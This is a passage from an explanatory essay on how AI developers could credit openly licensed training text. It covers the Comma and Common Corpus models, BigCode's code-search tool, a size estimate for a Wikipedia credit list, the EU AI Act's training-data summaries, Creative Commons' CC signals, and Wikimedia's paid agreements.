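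Cleaning the training data removed more of the information needed to give credit. Before training Comma, Kandpal and colleagues deleted repetitive text from some sources, including licence statements. Their original dataset still has the licence information, but the models had fewer chances to learn which notice belongs with which text. For Common Corpus, software replaced personal information, including web addresses, with realistic made-up substitutes. The replaced addresses could have included an author's homepage or a link to the licence. There are good reasons for these steps, such as privacy, but a developer who wants a model to give credit would need to exempt attribution notices from them.

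Neither project shows that open licences make good models impossible. The first Comma model, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens, beat older models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks. It did especially well on code but was weaker on common sense, probably because few people put open licences on hobby sites and personal blogs.

The quantity of open text is a greater limitation. Qwen3 8B, a newer model of similar size, was trained on 36 trillion tokens and beat Comma on most benchmarks. When Kandpal and colleagues trained a second model on 2 trillion tokens, they had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, so a shortage of open text can increase the number of passages that need credit.

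The two models trained on Common Corpus were much smaller. The larger one, with 1.2 billion weights, scored 79.7 percent on a multilingual grammar test, almost level with Google's Gemma 3 1B at 79.9 percent. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 52.6 percent against Gemma's 59.4, where guessing would score 50. Langlais and colleagues say that their collection is large enough only for small models. Pleias, the company behind the collection, also makes the Pleias-RAG models, which quote the documents they retrieve and so can at least credit those sources.

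BigCode released StarCoder with a search tool so that programmers could find where generated code came from and follow its licence. It had released a similar tool with an earlier model, SantaCoder. The earlier tool offered a quick check of whether a piece of code was in the training data and a full-text search that returned likely matches with their attribution.

The search tool came closer to the credit that licences require than a list of datasets did, because it started from the code that the programmer was about to use. But the programmer had to decide to search, whereas Copilot's later feature checks for matches automatically. Like other text matching, the tool could miss code whose variables had been renamed, or find a copy under the wrong licence. BigCode reported that StarCoder matched or beat an OpenAI model that had powered early versions of Copilot, so training only on permissively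 licensed code did not prevent it from being competitive at the time.

### A full credit list for English Wikipedia

Developers often say that they cannot credit millions of authors. For a source as orderly as Wikipedia, the list itself is easy to make. English Wikipedia has about 7 million articles. If each link takes 60 bytes, the whole list takes 420 megabytes:

7,000,000 × 60 bytes = 420,000,000 bytes

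A model with 7 billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes in a common format, so the list of links would add 3 percent to the download. Every link starts with the same 30 characters, so storing only the titles would halve the list's size. The list would still be manageable for a larger mixture of sources. Common Corpus has about 318 million documents in its science, code and web collections, which contain most of its licensed text. At 60 bytes each, their links would take 19 gigabytes.

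The list is impractical to read in full. Reading the Wikipedia links at one per second, without sleeping, would take 81 days. Printed at 50 to a page, they would fill 140,000 pages.

Whether the list satisfies CC BY-SA depends on what the developer is sharing. For a published dataset, a link beside each article, a licence notice and a note of any changes should be enough. For published weights, the list is better than a link to a dataset because it links directly to each article and remains available if someone else takes the dataset down. If a court treated memorised passages as copies, the developer could argue that the list credits all of them in a reasonable manner for a file of weights. An author could reply that the few hundred or few thousand relevant articles are too hard to find among millions from which the model retained nothing.

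The list of all 7 million articles is poor credit for a chatbot's answer, because a reader who is shown the river paragraph has no practical way to find the article it came from. The answer needs a link to that one article, which the developer's software could find by searching the stored articles for the recited words. The list would therefore be most useful as part of an index that the software checks before it shows the answer.

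Requiring the names of each article's authors would make the list longer but still publishable. If each name takes 15 bytes, five names per article would add 525 megabytes. Five is the number of principal authors that the GFDL requires for a modified version. Granado wrote that dozens of people license a typical article. Fifty names per article would add about 5.3 gigabytes, still less than the weights of a 7-billion-weight model.

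Collecting the names would be harder than storing them. The Common Pile includes only the latest version of each Wikipedia page, so its developers would also have to process the page histories. Many editors use pseudonyms, some edit without an account, and a paragraph may have moved from one article to another without its history. The developers would also have to decide whether someone who corrected a comma is an author. Wikipedia avoids these problems by accepting a link to the article as credit for everyone who edited it.

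That solution does not work for everything in Wikimedia's projects. Granado points out in the email that each photograph on Wikimedia Commons needs its own photographer's name and its own licence, which may differ from that of other photographs. Blogs and scientific papers also have authors who never agreed to share a single credit. For these works, a list of links is adequate only if each linked page still exists and names the author.

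### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training, regardless of any licence. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. It also covers models that a company keeps on its own servers.

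Before the EU's rules on training-data summaries applied, Luth's *The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) left open whether such a summary could count as attribution under a Creative Commons licence. The European Commission's template for these summaries, published in July 2025, makes that unlikely for most works. Companies must name the large public datasets they used. For websites they crawled themselves, they must list the top 10 percent of domains by the amount of content taken, though smaller companies may list fewer.

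If a company crawled 10 million domains, its summary could leave out 9 million of them. A historian's personal site with CC BY articles would probably be missing. A writer on a large blogging platform might find the platform listed, but couldn't tell from the entry whether the company used their posts. A list of domains also omits authors, licences and notes of changes. Luth thinks even the Pile's bare page addresses may fall short of what the licences require, and a domain is less specific than a page.

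The list credits Wikipedia best, since it at least gives the name that many readers would expect to see. But the entry would appear in a document on the company's website, not alongside any answer that repeats an article.

The low level of detail is deliberate. Under the Act's introductory text, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the authorities should take account of trade secrets. The summary is meant to help copyright owners and others exercise their rights. A publisher that finds its domain on the list may have a reason to investigate or to opt out of future training. The summary is useful evidence for such a publisher, but it is a poor substitute for credit. A company that has worked out which domains supplied the most text has probably handled the page addresses too, so it could publish a fuller list with little extra work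 if it were willing.

### How the plan for CC signals changed

Creative Commons has tried to address uses that its licences do not cover. In June 2025 it previewed CC signals, standard statements that people could attach to their work to say what they expect from AI developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Creative Commons introduces CC Signals framework for AI data use* (2025), the draft had four conditions, and a person could choose up to two. The first was credit. Two others were contributions of money or help in kind, either to the creators or to the wider community that the developer benefits from. The last was that the work be used only in open-source AI.

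Under the draft, the signal would at a minimum "require citation of the training dataset by the reuser". A chatbot that refers to a work in its answer would also have to cite the work and link to it.

The first part requires less than CC BY does when someone republishes an article, since naming Common Crawl would satisfy it without naming any author. The second part requires more than the licence, because an answer would need a link even if it took only a date from the page. The signal therefore fits the most realistic form of credit assistants can give, a link to the retrieved page, and covers the many answers that copy no expression.

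The proposal would be hard to enforce. Creative Commons said that the signals would be legally binding in some cases and only express a norm in others. Where a copyright exception already permits the use, a developer could legally ignore the request for credit unless it had agreed by contract to honor it. Compliance would then depend on developers' goodwill or public pressure.

Creative Commons planned to release an early version of its signals in November 2025, but in September 2026 it still described them in the future tense, as a framework that "will offer a spectrum of options" for when and how AI developers use a work. The 2025 draft focused on what developers should give in return, while the newer description also suggests choices about which uses to allow. Authors who want credit today therefore have the same licences as in 2025 and no finished signal to add to them.

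### Wikimedia's requests and paid agreements

eWeek's *Wikipedia Tells AI Firms to Stop Scraping and Pay* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation has directly asked AI companies for attribution and financial support. The Foundation has a practical reason for wanting credit. Granado's email explains that Wikipedia relies on volunteers, and that new ones come from readers who follow links back to the site and learn that they can edit it. A link in an answer could bring such readers, but a 420-megabyte file or an entry in an EU summary would bring almost none.

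Payment addresses the cost of serving crawlers, which could be large for the Wikimedia Foundation even if a company credited every article perfectly. In slides for an internet research group, Wikimedia reported that bots make 35 percent of its page views but cause 65 percent of its most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which the site can serve cheaply from stored copies, while crawlers request everything.

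Wikimedia Enterprise sells companies more convenient access to the same text. In January 2026, the Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity among its customers. According to Granado's email, the content customers receive remains under its open licences, so paying does not exempt them from the licence terms. The Foundation could hardly sell an exemption, because, as Luth points out, Wikipedia's editors keep the copyright in what they write.

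The agreements therefore preserve the existing duty to give credit, including its limits. The Foundation could use a contract to ask for more, such as a visible link whenever an answer draws on an article. A company that accepted such a clause would have to provide the link even where copyright law did not require it. The Foundation could also enforce the clause itself, whereas it would find the licence difficult to enforce because the editors hold the rights.

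The contracts are not public, so editors cannot check whether any customer has accepted a term like this. *Mining the commons*, which argues for a levy on heavy commercial use of Wikipedia by AI companies, warns against opaque payment terms that the community cannot oversee. It suggests reserving some of the revenue for smaller language editions and capping the share of Wikimedia's budget that comes from any one company. The cap would also help with credit, because the Foundation could more easily insist on links if it could afford to lose the customer.
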